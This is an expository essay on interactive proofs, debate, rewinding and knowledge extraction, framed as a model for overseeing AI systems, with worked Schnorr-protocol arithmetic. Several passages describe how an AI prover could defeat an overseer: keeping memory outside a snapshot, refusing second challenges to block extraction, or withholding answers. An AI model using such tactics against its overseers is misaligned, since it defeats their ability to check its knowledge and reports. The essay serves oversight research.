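# Rewinding and Knowledge Extraction in Interactive Proofs as a Model for AI Oversight

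## Provers, verifiers and the power to rewind

Rewinding, in cryptography, means returning one party in an exchange of messages to an earlier state and continuing from there with a different message. Cryptographers use it mostly on paper, in security proofs. To show that anyone who passes a certain test must hold a secret, they describe an algorithm called an extractor. It runs the test-taker's program, records its answer to one question, rewinds it to before that question, asks a different one and computes the secret from the two answers. To show that a conversation leaks nothing, cryptographers rewind the tester instead. Nobody rewinds either party in a live exchange. The primer *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017) compares rewinding to a time machine, and *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP* notes that a real prover cannot rewind the verifier it talks to.

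An overseer that runs an AI model on its own machine can rewind it. The overseer saves the model's complete state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The restored model carries no trace of the first question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and defines rewindable interactive proofs, in which the verifier may rewind the prover as an ordinary step of the protocol. The benefits of rewinding, and how far they extend beyond the mathematics, depend on a few definitions, most of them decades older than the idea of overseeing AI.

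### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker verifier. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions, usually partly random, before accepting or rejecting it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai published a closely related one the same year. The exchange must satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small probability, called the soundness error, whatever the prover does.

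Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a language model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has no time to read the whole schedule, so she picks one of its $J$ requirements at random, such as a speaker not being in two places at once or a room being free, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$. This guarantee is weak when only one requirement in a thousand is broken, and she might as well read everything. Spot checks are more useful when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. If a bad schedule must break a tenth of its requirements, it passes thirty random checks with probability $0.9^{30}$, about 4 per cent. Much of the ingenuity in modern proof systems goes into forcing false claims to be wrong in many places.

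The example also assumes that the schedule stays fixed. If the model produced entries only on request, it could move a talk after hearing which entry the organiser meant to check. A commitment prevents this. It is a message that fixes a value so that the sender cannot change it later. The usual digital version is a short fingerprint of the data, computed with a hash function, and its security depends on how hard it is to find other data with the same fingerprint. Rewinding is an alternative. Before each request, the organiser restores the model to the moment it settled on the schedule, so no answer can depend on her other requests.

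A witness is a piece of data that makes a claim easy to check, such as the completed grid of a sudoku or the factors of a large number. Formally, we fix a relation, which is a set of pairs $(x, w)$. The claim about an instance $x$ is that the relation contains $(x, w)$ for some witness $w$.

Cryptographers call a system a proof if it is sound against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power, and an argument if it is sound only against provers that compute efficiently. A more powerful prover could break the argument's cryptography, for instance by finding a second schedule with the same fingerprint. *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, a 2016 paper by Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and Nicholas Spooner, makes this distinction. Accepting the weaker guarantee often allows a faster system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct both kinds for checking an AI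 system's computations. One of their arguments needs only a constant number of rounds, while the number of rounds in their proofs increases with the depth of the computation.

The choice matters more for AI oversight than for, say, payments, because the prover may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues cite preprints from October 2026, still under review, in which AI systems claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. They also cite another preprint that builds on those claims to attack elliptic-curve cryptography. The claims may be wrong, but an overseer that uses a proof instead of an argument does not have to assume that the model is unable to break cryptographic assumptions.

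### The prover as a function

Suppose the organiser questions the model directly, and each room takes one speaker at a time. She asks whether the schedule has conflicts, and the model answers no. She saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the model's state at that point. She then asks where Dr Lindqvist speaks at ten o'clock, and the model answers the main hall. She restores the snapshot and asks instead who speaks in the main hall at ten, and the model answers Dr Osei. No conflict-free schedule fits both replies. If she had asked both questions in a row without restoring the snapshot, the model could have seen its reply about Dr Lindqvist and given a consistent answer.

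In symbols, let $f$ be the rule that turns the messages received so far into the next reply, let $r$ be the opening question, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two alternatives for the second. With rewinding the organiser obtains

$$f(r, a) \quad \text{and} \quad f(r, b),$$

and in an ordinary conversation she obtains $f(r, a)$ and then $f(r, a, b)$. The rule $f$ is the prover's next-message function. Guan and colleagues define it as the map from the common input $x$ and a sequence of verifier messages $(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_j)$ to the reply that the prover gives after receiving those messages in that order, and they let the verifier query this map on any sequence it likes.

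Querying the map $f$ gives a verifier the same power as restoring snapshots. The state of a deterministic machine after $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{j-1}$ depends only on its starting state, on $x$ and on those messages. So if the verifier restores the snapshot from that point and sends $\rho_j$, it gets $f(x; \rho_1, \ldots, \rho_j)$, whatever it has asked on other branches. Conversely, a verifier that wants the value of $f$ on a history it has never visited can restore the starting state and send the messages one at a time. The formal treatment can therefore use only the function $f$, without mentioning saving or restoring.

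Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the definition can accommodate this, but only if the snapshot includes the source of randomness. Zhang and colleagues model the language model as a fixed function of the dialogue so far and a private state, which holds its weights and any documents it has retrieved. They note that this state can also include the random choices. Guan and colleagues do the equivalent by treating a randomised cheat as a random choice among deterministic cheats, which means it succeeds no more often than the best of them.

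The snapshot must also include everything else the prover can use as memory. A model that writes a note to a disk outside the snapshot and reads it after the restore is no longer a function of the message history, and Guan and colleagues state that soundness then fails. Their guarantee is weaker in this respect than the classical one, which covers every cheating prover. However, *Interactive Oracle Proofs* lists several earlier proof systems that also make assumptions about the prover's structure, for example that it consists of several parts that cannot communicate, while putting no limit on its computing power. Rewindability is the same type of assumption, but the machine's owner can take steps to make it true.

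### One prover or two debaters

These definitions connect to AI through work on scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker overseer checks the work of a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of making limited human oversight suffice for training. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) counts a mechanism as successful only if it stays reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that drafts long legal contracts. Training it requires labels for whether a contract is sound, and a lawyer would have to read every passage of a contract to produce a single label. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory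 using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the subject still consists largely of theorems and experiments.

In the simpler of the two main designs, one model makes a claim and a verifier questions it, as the organiser did. In the other, debate, two models argue for competing answers in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate*. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge does not have to survey every consideration for and against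 each destination. If both agents play well, Bob's win on that line is evidence about all the lines they did not follow.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that an overseer who could count on a truthful model would have much less to worry about. In debate's favour, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate when questioning a single model than when watching a debate. The single model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judges had no protocol with a proven soundness error, so the experiments are evidence against unstructured questioning but not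 against single-prover proofs.

### How much a weak verifier can check

Complexity theory measures what such designs can do by sorting problems into classes. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Three classes matter for what follows, each contained in the next.

NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short witness that an efficient algorithm can check. One example is deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution. Finding a solution may take a very long time, but a completed grid is a witness that can be checked quickly.

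PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which side wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, since a program can explore every possible game while holding only one line of play in memory at a time. Another, from Irving and colleagues, is counting the prime numbers up to a given number of binary digits. Each candidate is easy to test, and the program only needs to keep a running total, but with a hundred digits there are $2^{100}$ candidates.

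In NEXP, the witness can be exponentially long. For example, a short program can describe, gate by gate, a logic circuit with $2^{100}$ inputs, and the problem is to decide whether any setting of the inputs makes the circuit output "true". A setting that does is a witness, but at $2^{100}$ bits it is too long for anyone to write down.

A verifier that checks a single message can handle problems in NP. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. This means that one prover, over many rounds of questions, can convince an efficient verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but not to problems outside it. With two provers that cannot communicate during the questioning, the verifier can handle NEXP. Irving and colleagues found that debate, like interaction with one prover, handles exactly PSPACE. For example, suppose Alice states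 how many primes lie below $2^{100}$ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this on the half he names, and after a hundred steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

The general argument is hardly longer. Write $H$ for the judge's efficient procedure and $q$ for the question. With one debater and one message, the debater wins if there exists an $x$ that makes $H(q, x)$ come out true, which is the definition of NP. With an opponent who may reply, the first debater wins if there exists an $x$ such that for all $y$ the judge still says yes. Letting the number of turns grow with the length of the question gives

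$$\exists x_0\, \forall y_0\, \exists x_1\, \forall y_1 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1, \ldots),$$

and formulas of this shape capture precisely the problems in PSPACE.

These results do not show that a trained model will play optimally. Irving and colleagues call them only analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all PSPACE problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, though it acknowledges the temptation to infer from the theorem that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

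### Human judgment as an oracle

A further gap separates the two designs. The theorems treat the judge as an algorithm, but nobody has written down an algorithm for human judgment. Complexity theorists handle such cases with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step and whose answers never depend on earlier questions. An oracle can stand for human judgment, a laboratory experiment or a database as large as the web. A result relativises if it still holds when all the parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

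DEBATE = PSPACE relativises almost trivially. If the judge's procedure $H$ needs an oracle, the judge consults it at the end of the debate, and the game between Alice and Bob does not change.

IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Its proof begins by translating logic into arithmetic. "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$, and "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. These expressions agree with the logic when the variables are 0 or 1, but they also have values elsewhere. For example, at $x=3$ and $y=5$ the expression for "or" equals $-7$. The proof works in a finite field, which here can be the integers modulo a large prime $p$. The prover makes claims about polynomials that summarise the formula over whole ranges of its variables, and the verifier tests each claim at a random element of the field. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points,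 so a false summary passes a test with probability at most $d/p$. The proof breaks relative to an oracle at the last step, where the verifier must evaluate the original formula by itself at a random point of the field.

Suppose one step of the formula asks a lawyer whether a contract is fair, where $x$ and $y$ record whether each of two clauses is absent (0) or present (1). She can answer for those values, but the verifier needs her verdict at $x=3$ and $y=5$, where none exists. One could invent answers at such points, but for a random oracle they would almost certainly not fit any single low-degree polynomial, and the verifier's tests rely on that fit. A different proof would not help, because, as Guan and colleagues report, Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the theorem is false in the presence of some oracles.

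In a June 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*, Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Simon Marshall proposed the heuristic that an interactive proof result must relativise to matter for AI safety, because the verifiers are humans, whom we can question but cannot rewrite as polynomials. On this view, the second debater is needed because of the oracle. One prover suffices for PSPACE without an oracle, but with an oracle it takes two competing provers. For NEXP, the debaters must also be able to cross-examine copies of each other that cannot see one another's answers.

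The two authors qualify the rule in several ways. They do not define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule, and they would welcome one, since methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule covers only the messy case in which something like a person does the verifying. Where a precise program can check the answers, other techniques become available, such as those in a line of work by Noga Amit and colleagues, who train models to prove to a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. Relativising is also not enough. A single oracle shared by everyone represents human intuition and its limits, but representing the limits of the machine's intuition requires a second oracle.

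The heuristic also limits what a single prover can do. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no interactive proof system can relativise for all computations. Intuitively, if the result depends on every one of a million oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by restricting the problem to computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and, separately, to oracles that do have sensible values throughout a finite field. Any database can supply an oracle of the second kind, because a standard construction extends its table of entries to a polynomial, but a person has no such table to extend.

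One may also doubt that a person is an oracle. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and in the formal work on debate its answers define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead make the human a verifier who can misjudge a check, with a reliability that depends on her expertise, her effort and the mental load of the check. They model fatigue separately, as a limit on the number of rounds. In their model, each additional check lowers the chance that a false claim gets through but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

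## How rewinding extracts a secret from a prover

In the schedule example, two replies from one snapshot exposed a contradiction. In other protocols the two replies are consistent, and together they determine a secret that neither reveals alone. Cryptographers use this effect to define what it means for a prover to know something.

### What it means for a machine to know something

A prover can claim that a witness exists, or it can claim to have one. For example, a hash function's outputs have a fixed length, so some two inputs must share an output. But a prover that has such a pair could break a commitment that relies on the function. *The Fiat—Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a case where ordinary soundness is meaningless, since there is no false claim to reject.

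Under the standard definition, a machine knows something if an efficient procedure with access to the machine can compute it. Damgård (2010) justifies this in *On Σ-protocols* by arguing that if you can get the information out, "it must somehow have been in there". He explains that the definition avoids the problem of deciding what it means for a machine to have a witness. The witness might have to appear in memory at some point, or it might be enough for the program to encode it in some form, in which case it is unclear how anyone could tell.

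The idea goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989; first version 1985). They observed that a proof usually conveys more than the truth of its conclusion. For example, showing someone a round trip through all the points of a network proves that such a trip exists, but also reveals the trip. According to *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992), they gave the intuition for proofs of knowledge but no formal definition. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir then gave a definition that required an extractor only for provers that convince the verifier with non-negligible probability, meaning at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the input.

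This leaves a gap, because a probability can be neither negligible nor non-negligible. It is negligible only if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover, Bob, who claims to know solutions to a sequence of logic formulas. He convinces the verifier with probability $n^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of the formula's longest clause. No single power of $n$ bounds his success from below, but it isn't negligible either, because every value of $k$ occurs infinitely often in the sequence. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution only after he convinces her that he already has it. The older definition doesn't guarantee an extractor that would let her prove she gives nothing away. That definition was adequate for the applications in Feige, Fiat and Shamir's own paper, but it caused problems when others reused it.

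Bellare and Goldreich's definition has no such threshold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a prover convinces the verifier on input $x$. The protocol has knowledge soundness with knowledge error $\kappa$ if there is an extractor that, for every prover with $\varepsilon > \kappa$, outputs a witness in an expected number of steps of at most

$$\frac{\text{a fixed polynomial in the length of } x}{\varepsilon - \kappa}.$$

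Roughly, $\kappa$ is the probability of convincing the verifier without knowing a witness. Extracting a witness is quick when the prover's success probability is well above $\kappa$, but may take a very long time when it is only slightly above.

The same extractor must work for every prover. It receives the public input and may query the prover's next-message function, but it doesn't see the prover's private inputs or random choices. Each query counts as one step, however long the prover takes to answer, so the definition also applies to provers with unlimited computing power. Bellare and Goldreich reject earlier writers' claim that it makes no sense to speak of what such machines know. Under their definition, the prover in Shamir's protocol for PSPACE can be said to know the computation it vouches for. An overseer of a more capable model needs a definition that doesn't limit the prover's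 computing power. If the overseer actually runs the extractor, it also has to supply the computing time that the prover's answers take.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol, published in 1989, is the usual example. Here the base is $g = 2$ and all arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Since $2^{11} = 2048 = 89 \times 23 + 1$, which is 1 modulo 23, exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover has a secret exponent $w = 7$ and has published $h = 2^7 = 128$, which is 13 modulo 23. It claims to know the power of 2 that gives 13.

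The prover picks a random number $r = 3$ and sends $a = 2^3 = 8$. The verifier sends a random challenge $c$ between 0 and 10. The prover replies with $z = r + cw$ modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if

$$g^z = a \cdot h^c \pmod{23}.$$

If the challenge is 4, the reply is $3 + 4 \times 7 = 31$, which is 9 modulo 11. The verifier computes $2^9$ and $8 \times 13^4$, and accepts because both are 6 modulo 23. The verifier has learned little about $w$, because the unknown $r$ masks $w$ in the reply.

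The extractor now restores the prover to the moment after it sent 8 and sends the challenge 9 instead. The reply is $3 + 9 \times 7 = 66$, which is 0 modulo 11. Again the check succeeds, since $2^0 = 1$ and $8 \times 13^9$ is 1 modulo 23. Both replies contain the same $r$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$w = \frac{9 - 0}{4 - 9} = \frac{9}{-5} = \frac{9}{6} = 9 \times 2 = 18 = 7 \pmod{11}.$$

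Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2 here, because $6 \times 2 = 12$, which is 1 modulo 11. The extractor can confirm the result by checking that $2^7$ is 13 modulo 23.

The calculation works even if the prover did not follow the protocol. Any two accepted replies $z$ and $z'$ to different challenges $c$ and $c'$ after the same $a$ satisfy $g^{z-z'} = h^{c-c'}$, so $w = (z-z')/(c-c')$. A prover that could answer two such challenges could therefore compute $w$ itself.

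A prover that doesn't know $w$ can prepare for one challenge. If it guesses that the verifier will send 4, it can pick the reply first, say $z = 5$, and solve the verifier's equation for the first message, which gives $a = 12$. The check succeeds if the challenge is 4, which happens one time in eleven. With numbers this small the prover could also find $w$ by trying all eleven exponents. In practice the number of possible exponents has dozens of digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the right one.

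A live verifier cannot obtain $w$ this way because only the extractor can rewind, as lecture notes from Stanford point out. If a live verifier could reset the prover, it would learn the secret too. Bellare and Palacio, in *GQ and Schnorr Identification Schemes*, note that every identification scheme built on a proof of knowledge is insecure against this attack, so protecting a secret from a verifier that can rewind requires a different design.

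### Special soundness and knowledge error

Schnorr's protocol has three messages. Anyone with two accepted conversations that share the first message but have different challenges can efficiently compute a witness. Many protocols have this property, called special soundness, and it reduces the extractor's task to finding two such conversations.

In another example, two networks are the same except for the names of their points, and the prover claims to know the renaming that turns the first into the second. The prover sends a third copy with freshly scrambled names, and the verifier asks how that copy matches either the first network or the second. The extractor gets both matchings by rewinding the prover and asking the other question about the same copy. It then finds the renaming by following one matching from the first network to the copy and the other from the copy to the second network.

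There are only two challenges, so a prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare a copy that matches one of the networks and succeed half the time, which makes the knowledge error $1/2$. Earlier definitions covered a protocol like this only after it had been repeated many times. Bellare and Goldreich treat a single round as a proof of knowledge with a large error and show that $m$ repetitions in sequence reduce the error from $\kappa$ to essentially $\kappa^m$. After twenty repetitions, the error is about one in a million.

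With $N$ equally likely challenges, special soundness gives a knowledge error of $1/N$. If the extractor needs $k$ accepted replies instead of two, the error is $(k-1)/N$, because a prover without the secret might prepare replies to $k-1$ challenges.

### How often one rewind succeeds

The extractor isn't given a list of the challenges the prover can answer. The prover's possible runs form a table with a row for each outcome of its random choices and a column for each of the $N$ challenges. An entry is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if not, and the prover's success rate $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of entries that are 1. Running the prover picks a random entry. Rewinding it to just after its first message and sending a new random challenge picks another entry in the same row.

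Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of the entries in row $i$ are 1s. Both picks are 1s with probability $\varepsilon_i^2$, but this includes the cases where the extractor happened to send the same challenge twice, which have probability $\varepsilon_i/N$. So the rewind succeeds in this row with probability $\varepsilon_i(\varepsilon_i - 1/N)$. The average of the squares $\varepsilon_i^2$ over all rows is at least the square of their average, so

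$$\Pr[\text{two accepted replies to different challenges}] \;\geq\; \varepsilon^2 - \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \;=\; \varepsilon\left(\varepsilon - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Bellare and Palacio call this the Reset Lemma. For a prover that succeeds half the time with eleven possible challenges, it gives $\frac12\left(\frac12 - \frac1{11}\right)$, or about 0.20.

The bound is close to exact when the prover's successes are spread evenly across the rows. A prover that can answer five challenges in half the rows and six in the other half has a success rate of $1/2$, and one rewind works about 21 per cent of the time. A prover that can answer every challenge in half the rows and none in the rest has the same success rate, but one rewind works 45 per cent of the time.

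The square matters when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\varepsilon = 1/1000$ and the number of challenges is very large, one rewind succeeds about once in a million attempts. The square also weakens security proofs, because an attacker who impersonates the prover with probability $\varepsilon$ yields an algorithm that finds the secret exponent with probability only about $\varepsilon^2$. Rotem and Segev call this the square-root barrier in *Tighter Security for Schnorr Identification and Signatures*. The best known attacks on Schnorr's scheme compute the exponent directly, but the proofs guarantee less security than those attacks suggest.

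An extractor that is allowed more than one rewind can do better by trying more challenges in the same row once it has found a 1, instead of starting again. But if the row has only one 1, the search for another never ends. Damgård shows by counting that more than half of all the 1s lie in rows where at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the entries are 1s, so the first success probably falls in one of these rows. In case it doesn't, his extractor runs a random timer alongside the search and starts again with a new row if the timer stops before the search finds another 1.

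*Compressed Σ-protocol theory* (Attema, 2023) gives a simpler method. Its extractor calls the prover once and gives up if the prover fails. If the prover succeeds, the extractor tries the remaining challenges once each, in random order, until it finds a second success or runs out. If the row has $\ell$ successes among $N$ challenges, the first call succeeds with probability $\ell/N$, and the search that follows takes at most $N/\ell$ further calls on average. The search therefore adds at most one call to the overall average, so the extractor makes at most two calls on average, regardless of $\ell$. It succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon - 1/N$, so repeating the procedure until it works takes at most $2/(\varepsilon - 1/N)$ calls on average. That is about five calls for the prover with $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and eleven challenges, and about 2,000 for the prover that succeeds once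 in a thousand times.

These are averages, and the worst case can be far longer. If there are $2^{128}$ challenges and the prover can answer exactly one, an extractor that happens to pick that one will search through all the others. This is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average, but an overseer with a fixed time limit would have to stop early and accept a lower chance of success. Attema reports that for zero-knowledge proofs with a constant number of rounds, an important class of protocols, no extractor with a hard time limit can achieve the full success rate. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* proposes a more restrictive definition that uses a hard limit.

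### Forgers and the forking lemma

Many protocols don't use a live verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing its first message. The prover can't easily choose a convenient challenge, because any change to its first message changes the hash. If the prover hashes a document along with the message, the resulting proof is a digital signature on the document.

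To extract a secret from someone who forges such signatures, cryptographers model the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random answer to every new query. The extractor simulates the oracle. It runs the forger, sees which query supplied the challenge in the forged signature, and rewinds the forger to just before that query. Then it answers the query differently and lets the forger continue. If the second forgery uses the same query, the extractor has two accepted conversations with the same first message. Pointcheval and Stern (2000) proved that this works often enough, a result known as the forking lemma, after the point where the two runs diverge.

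The difficulty is that the second forgery may use another query. Suppose the forger makes $q$ queries and produces a forgery that uses query $j$ with probability $\varepsilon_j$. These probabilities add up to $\varepsilon$. By the argument for the Reset Lemma, the fork succeeds with probability at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{q} \varepsilon_j\left(\varepsilon_j - \frac1N\right) \;\geq\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{q} - \frac1N\right).$$

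If a forger succeeds half the time with 100 queries and the number of possible challenges is huge, each fork is guaranteed only a 0.25 per cent chance of success. *On the Exact Security of Schnorr-Type Signatures* (2012) estimates that a reasonable chance of success takes about $q/\varepsilon$ rewinds, where $q$ is the number of queries and $\varepsilon$ is the forger's success probability, and notes that $q$ could be as large as $2^{60}$. A proof with this loss still rules out efficient forgers in principle, but it gives little assurance at the key sizes used in practice.

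### Trees of transcripts

If the verifier sends several challenges in turn, two conversations may not be enough. The extractor may need two different second challenges after each of two different first challenges, which makes four conversations arranged as a tree. In general, if a protocol has $\mu$ challenges and the extractor needs $k_i$ different values of the $i$th, the tree has

$$K = k_1 \cdot k_2 \cdots k_\mu$$

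branches, each a complete accepted conversation. With two values per challenge, a protocol with three challenges needs 8 conversations, one with ten needs 1,024 and one with thirty needs over a billion. Efficient protocols avoid this by halving the problem in each round, so that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size and $K$ stays polynomial.

The extractor builds the tree by recursion. It treats everything after the first challenge as a single prover whose reply is a complete subtree, then applies the one-challenge method to the first challenge. Attema proves that this takes at most $K$ calls to the prover on average and succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon - \kappa$. A simpler extractor that never makes more than $K$ calls, and stops at the first failure, has a guaranteed success probability of only $(\varepsilon - \kappa)^K$. If $\varepsilon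 - \kappa = 1/2$, that is 1 in 256 with eight branches and 1 in $2^{1024}$ with 1,024 branches.

More rounds also give a cheat more opportunities. In a typical protocol of this kind, guessing a single challenge correctly is enough to get through the rest, so the knowledge error is

$$\kappa = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\mu}\left(1 - \frac{k_i - 1}{N_i}\right),$$

where $N_i$ is the number of possible values of the $i$th challenge. With ten rounds, eleven challenges in each and $k_i = 2$, the error is 61 per cent. Designers therefore use enormous challenge sets. Until recently, researchers could not show that extraction works right down to this error. Attema reports that others had considered even a slightly weaker result out of reach with existing techniques.

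*Darlin* (2021), a system for proving that other proofs are valid, gives an example of an extractor for a practical design. The extractor needs a tree five levels deep, which takes at most $2K/\varepsilon$ calls to the prover. The prover's messages contain commitments to polynomials instead of the polynomials themselves, so a second extractor must then recover the polynomials for each branch.

The number of conversations can also be the wrong measure. Suppose the organiser's model commits to a schedule of 1,000 entries with a hash tree, which combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one, and she asks it to reveal ten entries at random. A model that has every entry but one can answer more than $10^{23}$ different requests without giving her the full schedule. If the model has every entry, she only needs replies that together cover the schedule, and 991 are enough if each reveals at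 least one new entry. Attema and colleagues therefore analyse protocols by which sets of challenges yield a witness, rather than by how many challenges are needed. The knowledge error in this example is $1 - 10/1000$, or 99 per cent, because a model missing one entry passes that often. Passing ten spot checks is good evidence that the model knows most of the schedule but very weak evidence that it knows all of it.

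The Fiat–Shamir transformation can weaken security especially when a protocol has many rounds. If the small Schnorr protocol is run five times in a row with a live verifier, a cheat must guess all five challenges and succeeds about once in 161,051 attempts. If the challenges come from a hash function, the cheat can work on one run at a time, changing its first message until the hash matches its guess. This takes about eleven attempts per run, or 55 in total. In the worst case, a prover that makes $Q$ hash queries can raise the knowledge error of a protocol with $\mu$ challenge rounds from $\kappa$ to roughly $Q^\mu \kappa$. Attema and colleagues prove that for a wide class of protocols whose knowledge error already allows for a lucky guess in any one round, it rises only to $(Q+1)\kappa$, however many rounds there are.

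### Extraction without rewinding

A straight-line extractor runs the prover only once. The hash tree is the standard case. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover must send every entry to the oracle to compute the fingerprint, so an extractor that sees the queries can read the schedule from them. Attema and colleagues note that this is the usual way to analyse proof systems built from interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover fixes long strings and the verifier reads only a few symbols. *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2021) treats the harder case of a prover that can query the oracle with a quantum computer. Straight-line extraction doesn't require building a tree of transcripts, but it depends on seeing the queries. A real hash function is a public program, and if the prover runs it internally, the extractor has no queries to read.

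The extractors described so far are black-box, meaning that they send messages to the prover and read its replies but never examine its program. A non-black-box extractor may depend on that program. Some cryptographers simply assume that such extractors exist. A typical knowledge assumption concerns machines that output a pair of numbers with a certain algebraic relation, which seems impossible to produce without knowing a particular exponent. Under the assumption, every efficient machine of this kind has a companion machine that outputs the exponent. *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption* (2012) uses an assumption of this type to recover a value that a cheating verifier has committed to, in a setting with many simultaneous conversations.

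This is of limited use to an overseer. The overseer has the AI model's program, but the assumption is only that a companion exists, and it provides no method for finding one. A rewinding extractor, by contrast, is an explicit procedure that works without any understanding of the model's internals.

### What the guarantee requires

The extractor needs a relation that someone can check. In Schnorr's protocol, anyone can raise 2 to the seventh power and compare the result with 13. An AI model might likewise claim to know the factors of a number or an input that crashes a program, and the overseer could test whatever the extractor produced. The overseer would also need a suitable protocol, because two replies to arbitrary questions do not generally combine into a witness. A model's beliefs are harder to extract, since there may be no independent test of whether the extractor has found the right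 one.

The theorem also guarantees extraction only if the prover's success probability $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\kappa$. A model that refuses to answer has $\varepsilon = 0$ whatever it knows, so failure to convince the verifier is not evidence of ignorance. Bellare and Goldreich state that their definition captures the knowledge a prover demonstrates in the interaction, which may be less than everything it knows.

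Finally, the snapshot must include the prover's random choices, so that the restored prover reuses the same $r$. Suppose the overseer instead restarts the Schnorr prover from the beginning, and the prover picks $r = 5$. Its reply to the challenge 9 is now $5 + 63 = 68$, which is 2 modulo 11. Combining this with the earlier reply of 9 gives $w = (9-2)/(4-9) = 3$, which is wrong because the two replies used different values of $r$, which don't cancel.

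At other times the prover must make fresh random choices so that the extractor can leave a bad row of the table. This complicates the definition of a proof of knowledge. For ordinary soundness, one can consider only deterministic provers, as Guan and colleagues do. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, show that considering only deterministic provers is not enough by itself for proofs of knowledge. The extractor's running time depends on $1/(\varepsilon - \kappa)$, and the average of this fraction over the prover's random choices can be far larger than its value at the average $\varepsilon$. They also show that the definitions for deterministic and probabilistic provers agree in all natural cases, including every problem in NP.

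Quantum provers are harder to rewind because reading a reply can disturb the state that produced it. For Schnorr-like protocols with $N$ challenges, earlier rewinding techniques gave a knowledge error of order $1/\sqrt N$ against such provers. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) improves this to order $1/N$, the same as for ordinary provers, if the protocol meets an extra condition called collapsing. With a million challenges, the error falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

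A model on conventional hardware doesn't have this difficulty, but it could keep a record outside the snapshot. Suppose a Schnorr prover records each first message it uses and refuses to answer a second challenge for the same message. The prover knows $w$ and convinces an ordinary verifier every time, but the extractor never gets a second reply.

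## Keeping secrets from a verifier that can rewind

A prover that refuses to answer a second challenge hinders an overseer, but the owner of the secret may want it to refuse. Cryptographers have worked since 1999 on protecting provers from verifiers that can rewind them. They started from zero knowledge, the guarantee that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

### Simulating a conversation

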